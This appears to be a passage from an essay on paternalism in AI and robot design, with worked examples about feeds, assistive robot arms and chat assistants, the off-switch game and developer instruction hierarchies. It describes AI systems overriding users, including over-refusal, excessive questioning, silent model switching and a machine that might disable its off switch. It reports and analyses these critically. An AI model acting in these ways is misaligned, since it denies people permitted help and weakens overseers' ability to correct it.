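One possible remedy comes from professional ethics. Doctors and lawyers also have power over people who can't easily check their work, so the law makes them *fiduciaries*, who must put the client's interests first. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) want to impose the same duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality on systems that read brain signals. One of their examples is a paralysed person guiding a robotic arm through an interface that detects both deliberate intentions and subconscious preparation for movement. A company could use the same access to steer that person's choices for someone else's benefit before the person noticed. They propose building the duties into the system's training and backing them with legislation and independent oversight. A duty of loyalty would rule out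 presenting a commercial choice as protection. An honest designer would still have to work out whether Amira is better off with a slower arm, and the duty would deter a dishonest designer only if outsiders could detect the breach.

### Is the gain worth the loss of autonomy?

Conly thinks autonomy is valuable, but not enough to justify leaving people to ruin themselves. She adds that being spared some decisions can increase our control over our lives. For example, she needs a safe car but doesn't want to work out the safety standards herself. Many defaults also spare people decisions like this.

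Suppose a feed's designer is considering a compulsory block on betting videos. It is worth 10 points to each person who would have regretted watching them and costs 2 points to each person who would have enjoyed them. Everyone also loses 1 point because the designer has taken the decision away. If *s* is the share of users who would have regretted watching, the average effect per user is

10*s* − 2(1 − *s*) − 1 = 12*s* − 3

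The block does more good than harm if *s* is above 25%. Suppose the designer instead turns the block on for everyone but lets anyone remove it with a tap. Eight in ten of the people it helps leave it on, and everyone else removes it with no real burden. The average effect is then 8*s*, which is better than the compulsory block unless *s* is above 75%. For any share between 25% and 75%, compulsion would be better than doing nothing but worse than the removable block. This is why Conly's fourth test, the comparison with alternatives, is so important. Sunstein expects that a full cost-benefit analysis will usually favour approaches that leave people free to choose.

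Some philosophers reject weighing autonomy against other benefits. In his review, Dworkin reads Mill as holding that running one's own life is part of what makes it go well, so liberty isn't just another benefit to add to the total. He also points out that hospitals let competent patients refuse any treatment, even when refusing will plainly harm them. That right is hard to explain with a rule that always maximises benefit. Arneson disagrees, arguing in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg assembled the best available arguments against hard paternalism and that they all fail.

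Another objection is that paternalism is insulting. According to Cornell, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin defines it as substituting your judgement for someone else's, on a matter that is theirs to decide, because you think yours is better. The substitution need not be for their good. Her example is taking over another person's question at a seminar to phrase it properly. By this definition, designers who train an assistant to answer a "better" question than the one a user asked may be acting paternalistically, although they do not meet Dworkin's third condition.

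Jonathan Quong makes a related argument, which Turner (2024) describes and rejects in *Paternalism at a Distance*. Quong holds that a paternalist treats adults as though they couldn't look after their own interests, and so denies their status as free and equal citizens. Turner replies that saying someone has made an error doesn't imply that they lack the ability to choose. He adds that equal moral status doesn't depend on equal ability, since people who are bad with money deserve as much consideration as anyone else. He accepts the more practical concern that a policy aimed at people's failings may lead others to look down on them.

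Turner's reply seems right about single, well-founded judgements. Cornell reaches a similar view by asking what an intervention implies. You can respectfully tell a friend that cakes are his weakness, but not that he can't run his life. Cornell imagines two people trying to help a friend quit smoking. One secretly removes the cigarettes from their luggage before a fishing trip in the wilderness. The other never forces anything, but tapes photographs of the smoker's children to the packets, emails him pictures of diseased organs and makes him ask permission each time. Cornell finds the second friend's conduct worse, although it is much easier to resist. If he is right, an assistant that adds a gentle warning to every reply could be more disrespectful than one with a single firm limit.

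Cornell thinks paternalism is more insulting when it singles people out. A seat-belt law applies to everyone, while a rule for one disadvantaged group implies that its members are less competent than others. Quong worries instead that general rules are disrespectful because they ignore how people differ. Turner favors general rules because the state can apply them without examining anyone's character.

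Imposing the same limit on every user restricts many people it doesn't suit. Restricting only those who seem to need it requires the software to classify particular people as impulsive, fragile or immature, and they are the people most likely to feel insulted. Designers can largely avoid both problems by offering everyone the same limit and letting each person decide whether to use it.

### If some default is unavoidable

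Thaler and Sunstein argue that opposing all paternalism is incoherent. In their example, a cafeteria manager has to put some food at the front of the counter, and whatever she puts there will sell better. Since she can't avoid influencing customers, she might as well influence them for the better. Software defaults also strongly affect what people end up with, so a designer could make the same argument.

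Cornell points out that although the manager must arrange the food somehow, she need not base the arrangement on what she thinks is good for people. She could arrange it at random, or in whatever way is easiest for her staff. A customer can therefore accept that every arrangement has some influence and still object to the manager's claim to know best.

Often, designers can also set the default to what most users would choose if asked. Thaler and Sunstein say that libertarian paternalists try to move people towards what is good for them, rather than track their anticipated choices. A default that is an honest best guess about what users want is therefore not paternalistic, even when the guess is wrong. In the cafeteria, this option may not exist because customers have no preference until they see the counter. But Amira wanted her napkin before the robot moved, and many people know whether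 they want the next video to start by itself. A designer can also ask new users to choose.

Defaults are unavoidable, so designers may pick a starting point. That doesn't justify making the starting point hard to leave, which is always a further decision. If leaving takes seven steps, or the app repeatedly fails to save the user's choice, the default is no longer a nudge by Thaler and Sunstein's definition. Small delays also add up. If restoring a preferred feed takes four seconds and someone has to do it ten times a day, they spend about four hours a year on it.

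Conly argues that no clear line separates making an option costly from removing it, since a high enough tax on cigarettes works like a ban for anyone who can't afford them. She uses this to defend bans, but it also counts against sticky defaults. Designers who make a default hard to leave can't excuse it by saying users are technically free to change it. They need to show, as they would for a compulsory rule, that the intervention works and that its benefits outweigh the loss of control.

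### A user in crisis

Suppose someone tells a chat assistant late at night that they want to die, and asks which of their tablets are the most dangerous. This is much like the case of the man at the bridge. The wish may come from a depression that will lift, but death is permanent. Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the argument that we would all agree to short interventions to prevent suicide, because we know that anyone can become depressed. The interventions would be used to find out whether we were ill and, if so, to try to treat us.

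This reasoning supports intervening to delay the act and find out more. The assistant can ask directly whether the person is thinking of suicide, give them a crisis line and decline to rank the tablets. Declining is a mild interference at most. Dworkin leaves it open whether hiding sleeping pills from a suicidal spouse limits that person's liberty at all, and nobody is entitled to an assistant's help with an overdose. Even people who believe that a competent adult may choose to die can accept the refusal, because allowing someone to act doesn't oblige anyone to help them.

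The same reasoning does not support secrecy, or restrictions that continue for weeks after a user has turned out to be safe. Withholding information that a person has a right to is itself a standard form of paternalism, so moving a distressed user to another model without telling them needs a separate justification.

A detector will flag many people who are not in crisis, and a brief question burdens them much less than a refusal to continue. In the luxury-bag part of Lee's test, however, Claude averaged four questions per reply to the distressed character and sometimes asked seven. Lee cites psychological research showing that people who feel their freedom is threatened tend to resist or ignore what they hear. Seven questions at once might therefore put off a real person who would have answered one.

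### A limit the user asked for

Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged for release. The sailors restrained him with his consent, so they weren't acting paternalistically.

Suppose that on Monday Martin tells his feed to show him no betting videos until the football season ends, even if he asks for them. On Saturday, during a match, he asks. If the feed still refuses, it doesn't meet Dworkin's second condition for paternalism, lack of consent, because Martin agreed to the refusal in advance. The refusal also isn't an override, because it follows his own instruction rather than something the designer built in.

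Martin's Saturday request to cancel the limit is still evidence of what he wants, so the designer needs a reason to rank it below his Monday instruction. The reason is that on Monday he foresaw this moment and said what should happen. The instruction would have less force if he had agreed to it in a long list of terms, or if something had happened that he hadn't considered, such as getting a job reporting on the gambling industry. A delay can handle both the match and a new job. If Martin can cancel the limit at any time but the cancellation takes effect 24 hours later, the match will be over by then, but he will still have the job. The designer should explain the delay when Martin sets the limit, so that he consents to that too.

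Consent that someone *would* have given is much weaker than consent they actually gave. Cornell objects that people subjected to paternalism typically haven't consented, and that claiming they would or should have doesn't change this. Regret isn't consent either. Many smokers wish they had never started, but few have asked a friend to lock up their cigarettes. Similarly, when Martin pressed "Not interested", he wasn't asking to be refused if he later changed his mind.

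### A disabled user who accepts the risk of spilling

Amira wants to carry a full mug of tea to the table, steering the robot arm herself at normal speed. The robot estimates that she will spill some on one morning in ten. It could cut that to one in fifty by limiting her speed and keeping the mug level, but she would then have little control over the arm.

Robert Perske, an American writer and campaigner, argued in 1972 that people with intellectual disabilities need the "dignity of risk". He thought carers who shielded them from every ordinary danger also denied them ordinary respect and the chance to grow. The phrase is now used in disability and elderly care generally. The idea applies to Amira because most adults carry hot drinks every day, sometimes spill them, and would be surprised if a manufacturer stopped them.

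The argument for overriding her fails if she knows the odds, because then she isn't making a mistake about them. Whether a wet table matters more than making her own breakfast depends on her values, and the designer has no special ability to judge that. A soft paternalist could insist on telling her the odds, much as someone might warn the man at the bridge, but would then have to let her proceed. Given Cornell's point about disadvantaged groups, the same limit would also insult her more than it would most people, because others so often decide what is safe for disabled people.

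Some restrictions remain reasonable. Scalding tea in Amira's lap could injure her badly, especially if she can't feel the burn or move away, so the designer has more reason to check that she understands this risk than to check that she understands the risk of staining a tablecloth. A lid might remove most of the danger without reducing her control, so it would be preferable to a speed limit under Conly's fourth test. If a carer sits within reach of the arm, a limit that protects the carer isn't paternalism towards Amira. The manufacturer may also worry about being sued, which is a genuine interest, but it should say so openly and not present this as concern for her safety.

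### A teenager

Mill held that anyone who interferes with a sane adult must justify the interference, but that with a child, whoever objects to it must justify the objection. Infante and colleagues observe that a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate is not correcting a mistake. The child wants the chocolate because it really is pleasant, and the parent overrules that desire.

Cornell quotes an earlier essay in which Dworkin describes such parenting as a wager that the child will later see the restrictions were wise. Designers can ask whether a teen version's users will later see each of its limits the same way. A student sent to a study mode when she wanted the answer may well be grateful at 25 that she learned the subject. She is unlikely to be grateful for a filter that blocked a factual question about contraception or being gay, because it could have left her ignorant or alone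 when she needed help.

Two of the four premises are easier to accept when the user is a teenager. Teenagers have less experience to learn from, and a restriction now can protect their freedom later, for instance by keeping them away from something addictive. Youth doesn't make the other two premises easier to accept. A parent knows the child and will still be there in ten years to see whether the restriction helped, while a company has an estimate of the user's age and some conversations, and its filters may not work.

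A 17-year-old is months away from making these decisions alone, and a system that treats them like a 13-year-old gives them no practice. Cornell notes that help can be condescending even when the person lacks the capacity to choose. A teen version that explains each refusal, relaxes some limits with age and lets users challenge those limits would still be paternalistic, but it would give teenagers practice in judging for themselves.

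## How much weight to give the user

A designer who accepts that Amira should be allowed to risk spilling her own tea still has to decide how sure the robot must be before it acts for her, and how easily she can stop it. AI safety researchers have studied a simplified version of this decision, in which a machine either acts on its own estimate of what a person wants or lets the person choose.

### The off-switch game

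*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine that serves one person but is uncertain what that person wants. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow or stop it.

Suppose Amira's robot arm could clear away her breakfast bowl. The probability that she has finished is 0.6. Clearing the bowl is worth 2 points to her if she has finished and −3 points if she hasn't. Leaving it is worth 0.

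Acting unasked = 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0

If the robot asks first, Amira can stop it when she is still eating. But she sometimes presses the wrong button, with probability *e*:

Asking first = 0.6 × 2 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 3 × *e* = 1.2 − 2.4*e*

Asking is better whenever *e* is below 50%, the point at which her answers are no better than a coin toss.

Now suppose the designer's prior wrongly puts the probability that she has finished at 0.95. The robot then calculates that acting unasked is worth 1.75 points and asking is worth 1.9 − 2.05*e*, so it stops asking once *e* exceeds about 7%. If Amira presses the wrong button one time in ten, the robot acts unasked because it expects to gain 0.055 points by doing so. In reality, she gets 0 points on average, when asking would have given her 0.96.

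| Robot's probability that she has finished | Estimated value of acting | Estimated value of asking, if she errs 10% of the time | Error rate above which it stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.96 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.38 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 1.75 | 1.70 | 7% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general results behind this pattern. If the person never errs, waiting is never worse than acting, and it is better if the machine has any doubt about whether the action would help. A machine that is certain will wait only for someone who never errs, because it treats any objection as a mistake.

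The paper's example of someone who shouldn't get an off switch is a toddler alone in a self-driving car. The paper adds that this reasoning wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, since the toddler's problem is limited understanding. Amira knows whether she has finished eating, and her errors come from her hands. A designer can reduce these errors with a larger button. Cutting *e* from 20% to 5% raises the true value of asking from 0.72 to 1.08.

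In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty about its customers, so programming a robot to be as unsure as possible is no solution either. Unnecessary doubt reduced the robot's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. These simulations assume bell-shaped beliefs and a particular pattern of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions and shows that the robot's choice still depends on only five statistics.

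The game doesn't account for how much an interruption bothers the user. In the 0.9 row of the table, asking a question gains Amira 0.09 points, so it isn't worth asking if the interruption is worse for her than losing 0.09 points. The game also assumes that her answer is the machine's only source of information. "The Off-Switch Game" warns that a machine with other sources might disable its off switch, learn more elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

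Another assumption is that the machine works only for its user. Suppose the action is starting a video, the values for the viewer are the same, and the company gains *k* points whenever the video plays. At the true probability of 0.6 and an error rate of 10%, the video plays every time if the feed doesn't ask and 58% of the time if it asks first. Counting both parties equally, acting unasked is worth *k* and asking is worth 0.96 + 0.58*k*. Acting unasked is better only if *k* is above about 2.3, which is more than the viewer can gain from the video. If the company gives its own points three times the weight of the viewer's, acting unasked is better once *k* is above about 0.8.

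### When inferring beats obeying

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that doing what a person says isn't always best for that person, even after the machine has asked. In the paper's model, a person gives a robot an order in each round. The robot either obeys or does what it estimates the person would like most, based on all the orders so far. The person sometimes gives a bad order, though very bad orders are rarer than slightly bad ones.

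If the robot's model of the person is correct, the best inferring robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and it does better if the person ever makes mistakes. Suppose Amira always wants tea at breakfast but presses "coffee" by mistake one morning in ten. An obedient robot brings the right drink 90% of the time. A robot that has received 18 orders for tea and two for coffee can conclude that the coffee orders were mistakes and bring tea every day. Milli and colleagues also show that the inferring robot's eventual advantage is larger for people who make more mistakes, but that it takes longer to work out what those people want.

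A wrong model can reverse the result. Suppose instead that Amira sleeps badly one night in five, wants coffee after those nights and tea after the rest, and presses the wrong button only 5% of the time. The robot's model doesn't include how she slept. Obeying her gets her the right drink 95% of the time, while bringing tea every morning does so only 80% of the time.

The simulations in the paper showed the same pattern. Robots whose models left out something the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that simply obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more often than necessary but still did better than the obedient ones. Designers should therefore prefer a model that includes too much to one that includes too little. In 2026, the assistants in the PairPref test made a mistake like the one about coffee by applying a saved preference to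 a situation it didn't fit.

One remedy in the paper is for the robot to obey the first ten orders and check whether each would be the best choice under some preference it can represent. Unless nearly all of the orders pass this check, the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, this improved results when features were missing and otherwise did not make them worse.

The check wouldn't help Amira, however. Each order for coffee is consistent with her liking coffee, so the robot would pass its own test and keep bringing tea. It would have to learn from what happens next, such as her sending the tea back. The simulated people also made random errors rather than the systematic ones real people make. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually judge when to follow orders, but that designers should err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

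### The designer's objective as evidence

Designers make mistakes too, and a machine can allow for them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the objective it receives as evidence of what its designer wanted. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She tests it only on grass and dirt paths. The robot later encounters lava, which her objective doesn't mention, and may drive straight in if it takes the objective literally.

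The method assumes that designers tend to choose objectives that work well in the situations they test:

Probability of the written objective ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in testing)

Here β represents how good the robot assumes the designer is at writing objectives. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer from the written objective which ones Alice might have meant. "Lava is harmless" and "lava is disastrous" lead to identical behaviour where there is no lava, so her tests can't distinguish them and the robot stays unsure. In one version of the calculation, the robot treats the written objective as if it had watched an expert give β demonstrations. The objective then counts as a limited number of observations, like the prior in the music app.

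The robot also needs a rule for acting under uncertainty. Suppose the route through the lava takes 4 steps, the way round takes 8, and each step loses the robot 1 point. The robot assigns equal probability to crossing the lava being worth 0, −10 or +10 points. The average is 0, so a robot that plans by averages takes the lava route, expecting to lose only 4 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst possibility instead. In the worst case the lava route loses 14 points, so the robot takes the longer way and loses 8.

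"Inverse Reward Design" tests a robot that treats its stated objective as evidence of what the designer wanted. On simulated maps where lava covered 5% of the ground, this robot entered the lava less often than one that took the objective literally, even when the designer had no label for lava. It did worse when other software first classified every patch of ground as grass, dirt or target, because lava could then be mistaken for something familiar. The paper acknowledges that such a cautious robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

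The same reasoning applies to Martin's feed, where the designer gave watching a weight of 10 and a dislike −2. Suppose the designer tuned these numbers on viewers who finish the videos they like and skip the ones they reject. Many other weights would have ranked those viewers' videos in the same order. Martin finishes videos on a topic he has rejected, so the tuning gives little guidance about what the designer would want for him. A feed that used this method would treat his case as unsettled and could ask him.

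But the method recovers what the *designer* wanted. If the company wanted watch time because it sells advertisements, even a perfect inference would recover watch time. The method also needs a designer who knows the true objective at some level. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, describes the true objective as one the designer "knows implicitly". Alice surely knew that she didn't want her robot in lava, but no engineer has that kind of knowledge about whether Amira wants coffee. The 2017 paper expects that follow-up questions to the designer will be important, but on personal matters the machine should put those questions to the user.

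### What two developers let people change

Companies that make chat assistants have written down whose instructions take priority. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Both documents put the company's own rules first, then the instructions of businesses that build products on the model, then those of users.

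| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Users can change | Style and most other defaults, some of them only with an explicit instruction | Defaults such as tone and bluntness, as far as the business allows |
| Business customers can change | Defaults for their own product, with instructions that outrank the user's | Defaults for their own product, and how much its users can change |
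| Neither can change | Top-level rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb | A short list of absolute limits, such as no serious help with biological weapons, and some basic protections for users |

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the order of authority as root, system, developer, user and guideline. The hard rules are at the root and system levels. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that defaults that only an explicit instruction can change are at the user level, and those that a hint can change are guidelines. For example, OpenAI says that someone who asks the model to "roast" them should generally get the insults, despite a low-level rule against abuse.

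OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover. The October revision removed most of the detailed style rules so that style can follow people's preferences. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should still be objective unless explicitly asked not to be, so it shouldn't argue for a point of view just because it guesses that the user would like to hear it.

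KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the revision also covers memory, and that the model shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. An inferred preference must never outrank an explicit instruction from the same or a higher level. This rule gives up the advantage Milli and colleagues found in inferring what people want, but it protects users from wrong inferences about them. It also means a business's explicit instruction overrides anything the model has inferred about the user.

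OpenAI warns, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". If a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out and help them think it over. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

Anthropic's constitution takes a similar position. When someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. It should also scrutinise requests to loosen a safeguard more than requests to be more careful. Users also have protections that a business can't remove: Claude should tell them what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere; give basic safety information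 when someone's life is at risk; and never deny being an AI to a person who sincerely asks.

The larger difference is in method. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic's emphasises character and virtue. Clear rules make a model's behaviour easier for users to predict, but a model with good judgement may do better in cases nobody foresaw. Mowshowitz also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard cases.

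Neither document guarantees how a model behaves. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. The refusals that Pattison and colleagues counted in early 2026, for instance, are hard to reconcile with either company's stated respect for people's choices.

### The design choices

The simplest way to give users more weight is a *dial* that lets them set how much the system does. Only Amira knows how much speed she would give up for control, and in the study by Gopinath and colleagues, people often chose a slower setting than one they had already tried. But most people leave a dial near its starting point, as Collier's participants did, so whoever chose that point keeps much of the influence. A designer can avoid this by asking each user to set the dial before first use, with no value filled in.

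A *cap* on the system's share protects people who never touch a setting. If the user and the robot push in opposite directions, the user prevails when

(1 − α) × user's command > α × robot's command

The limit on the robot's share of control, 0.5 when user and robot push equally hard, falls to 0.25 for someone who can push only a third as hard as the robot. The robot that Fu and colleagues tested in 2026 never took more than a tenth of the control, so it would stay within the limit even for a user with an eighth of its strength. But people who push weakly often need the most help, and a low limit denies it to them. They would lose less help if the limit applied only when their commands conflicted with the robot's, provided the robot can tell a deliberate push from a tremor.

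*Weight that grows with evidence* can mean two things. As a system learns about a user, it can rely less on the designer's prior, as the music app should have done. It can also rely less on the user's latest instruction and more on what it has inferred about the user, as the inferring robot does. The first is almost always desirable. The second helps people who make many slips, but it makes a change of mind look like another slip. A designer can allow the first and limit the second by letting the system use inferences to fill gaps in a request but never to contradict a clear one.

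*Asking when unsure* works best when the stakes are high and the question is easy. KIberblick gives an example from the Model Spec, in which an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user if a payee's bank details have changed. The agent rarely asks, so the user has reason to read the question when it does. Users have less reason to read frequent questions, which annoyed the people who tested CASPER. A company could also wear people down by repeatedly asking whether they are sure they want less of something.

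*Lasting choices* preserve evidence the user has already given. Dutch courts have made it a legal duty to preserve a user's choice of a feed without profiling. It is hard to know which choices a person meant to last. Someone who changes a setting usually expects it to stay changed, while someone who asks a chatbot for a short answer may want only that answer to be short. If a system saves every remark, it will apply many of them in the wrong place, but if it saves none, people have to repeat themselves. It helps to show users a list of what the system has saved and let them delete items.

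Telling users about an override lets them correct a mistake they might otherwise never discover. The subscribers whose messages ChatGPT moved to another model in 2025 could ask which model was active, but people ask only if they already suspect a switch. An automatic label removes the need to ask. Labelling a model switch has little downside, but in a feed, a note under every post about the weights used to rank it would bury the few notes that matter. Detailed notice can also help someone get round a rule that protects other people. Telling users that a limit applies, without explaining how the system detects violations, avoids most of that risk.

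*Stricter rules for severe or irreversible harm* follow from the off-switch calculation. If a bad outcome loses 30 points instead of 3, even a machine that is correctly 95% sure should ask, because acting is worth 0.4 and asking is worth 1.56 if the person errs 10% of the time. If the machine is correctly 60% sure, asking is worth −0.12, so the person is better off if it never takes the action, even with their approval. This supports a fixed ban, but only if people are as careless about grave matters as about small ones. In the model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, people are much more careful about grave matters, so asking would be better than a ban. Fixed rules also tend to spread, because a company can describe almost anything as potentially severe.

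### A feed setting

Suppose Martin turns on a setting for fewer betting videos in his feed. A good design would keep the setting on until he changes it. It would also cap betting videos, at one in 50 for example, instead of just penalizing them, because a high enough prediction that he will watch can outweigh a penalty. His settings could show when the feed has reached the limit.

The harder problem is what to do when he starts watching betting videos again. Suppose that restoring a topic is worth 2 points to someone who wants it back. For someone who doesn't, unwanted recipes cost 1 point and unwanted betting tips cost 10. Restoring the topic unasked is better than leaving the limit in place if the probability that the person wants it back is above

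cost / (cost + 2)

The threshold is 33% for recipes and 83% for betting tips. Renewed viewing might raise the probability to about 50%, which is enough to bring back recipes but not betting tips.

Designers who accept these numbers could still disagree about whether to ask Martin. One might ask him once, on a quiet day, while another might never ask because the question could tempt someone who is trying to stop gambling. They might also disagree about whether "fewer" means one video in 50 or one in ten, but Martin could decide that himself if the setting let him choose a number. Designers can't determine from data about Martin how much revenue the company should give up.

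### A feeding robot

On days when her hands are tired, Amira has a robot feed her with a fork. She should choose the food and when the fork approaches, since both depend on what she wants right then. The robot can choose how to pick up a piece of melon, which few people have strong feelings about. If she keeps nudging the fork to one side, the robot should reduce its share of control, as Javdani and colleagues suggested.

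The robot should need less evidence to stop than to go. Suppose it detects a movement that could be either a signal to stop or a tremor. An unnecessary stop loses Amira time, which counts as 1 point of harm, while ignoring a real signal near her face could do 50 points of harm. Stopping is right if the probability of a real signal is above 1 in 51, or about 2%, so the robot should stop even when the movement is 95% likely to be a tremor. For someone with a constant tremor, this rule would make eating almost impossible. The remedy is a clearer signal, such as turning the head away, rather than a higher threshold.

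Asking before every bite is more debatable. Bhattacharjee's participants didn't notice a staged five-second delay, which suggests the wait matters little, but confirming 30 bites is tiring for someone who finds each button press hard. A designer might require confirmation until Amira turns it off, or start with a fixed rhythm that she can interrupt.

Designers might also disagree about whether to let her control the fork's speed. Giving her a dial would respect her judgement, and one of Bhattacharjee's participants wanted to control the speed even if the robot decided everything else. But a fast fork near her eyes could do permanent damage. Some designers would set a limit there that she can't change. Others would let her raise it after a demonstration, on the grounds that the risk is hers. Tests of how often the fork misses and how hard it hits would narrow this disagreement, because she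 loses very little if a safe limit barely slows the meal.

### A request to a chat assistant

Sofia has connected a chat assistant to her email. Late one evening, she tells it to write her manager a furious email refusing a weekend shift and send it immediately. The assistant should write the email she asked for. If it quietly softened the wording, it would override her on a decision that is hers to make, and she might not notice until her manager replied.

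Sending the email is different because she can't take it back once her manager has read it. According to OpenAI's release notes, agents should prefer reversible approaches, so the assistant could schedule the email for ten minutes later and tell her how to cancel it or send it sooner. Mowshowitz reports that the October revision moved the section on side effects from root level to user level. A user can therefore tell the assistant to skip this caution, although users may already have been able to do that in practice.

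"Send it at once" could be that explicit instruction. One designer would have the assistant treat it that way, mention the risk in a sentence and send the email, since Sofia knows her manager and the assistant doesn't. Another would have it ask once more, because she gave the instruction before seeing the draft and may feel differently when she reads it. Both approaches fit OpenAI's published passage on angry emails, under which the model should help people reflect, with no stated limit on how long it may delay them. The case for asking again is much weaker if Sofia has already told the assistant never to ask before sending, because that instruction covers situations like this one and asking anyway would assume she hadn't meant it.
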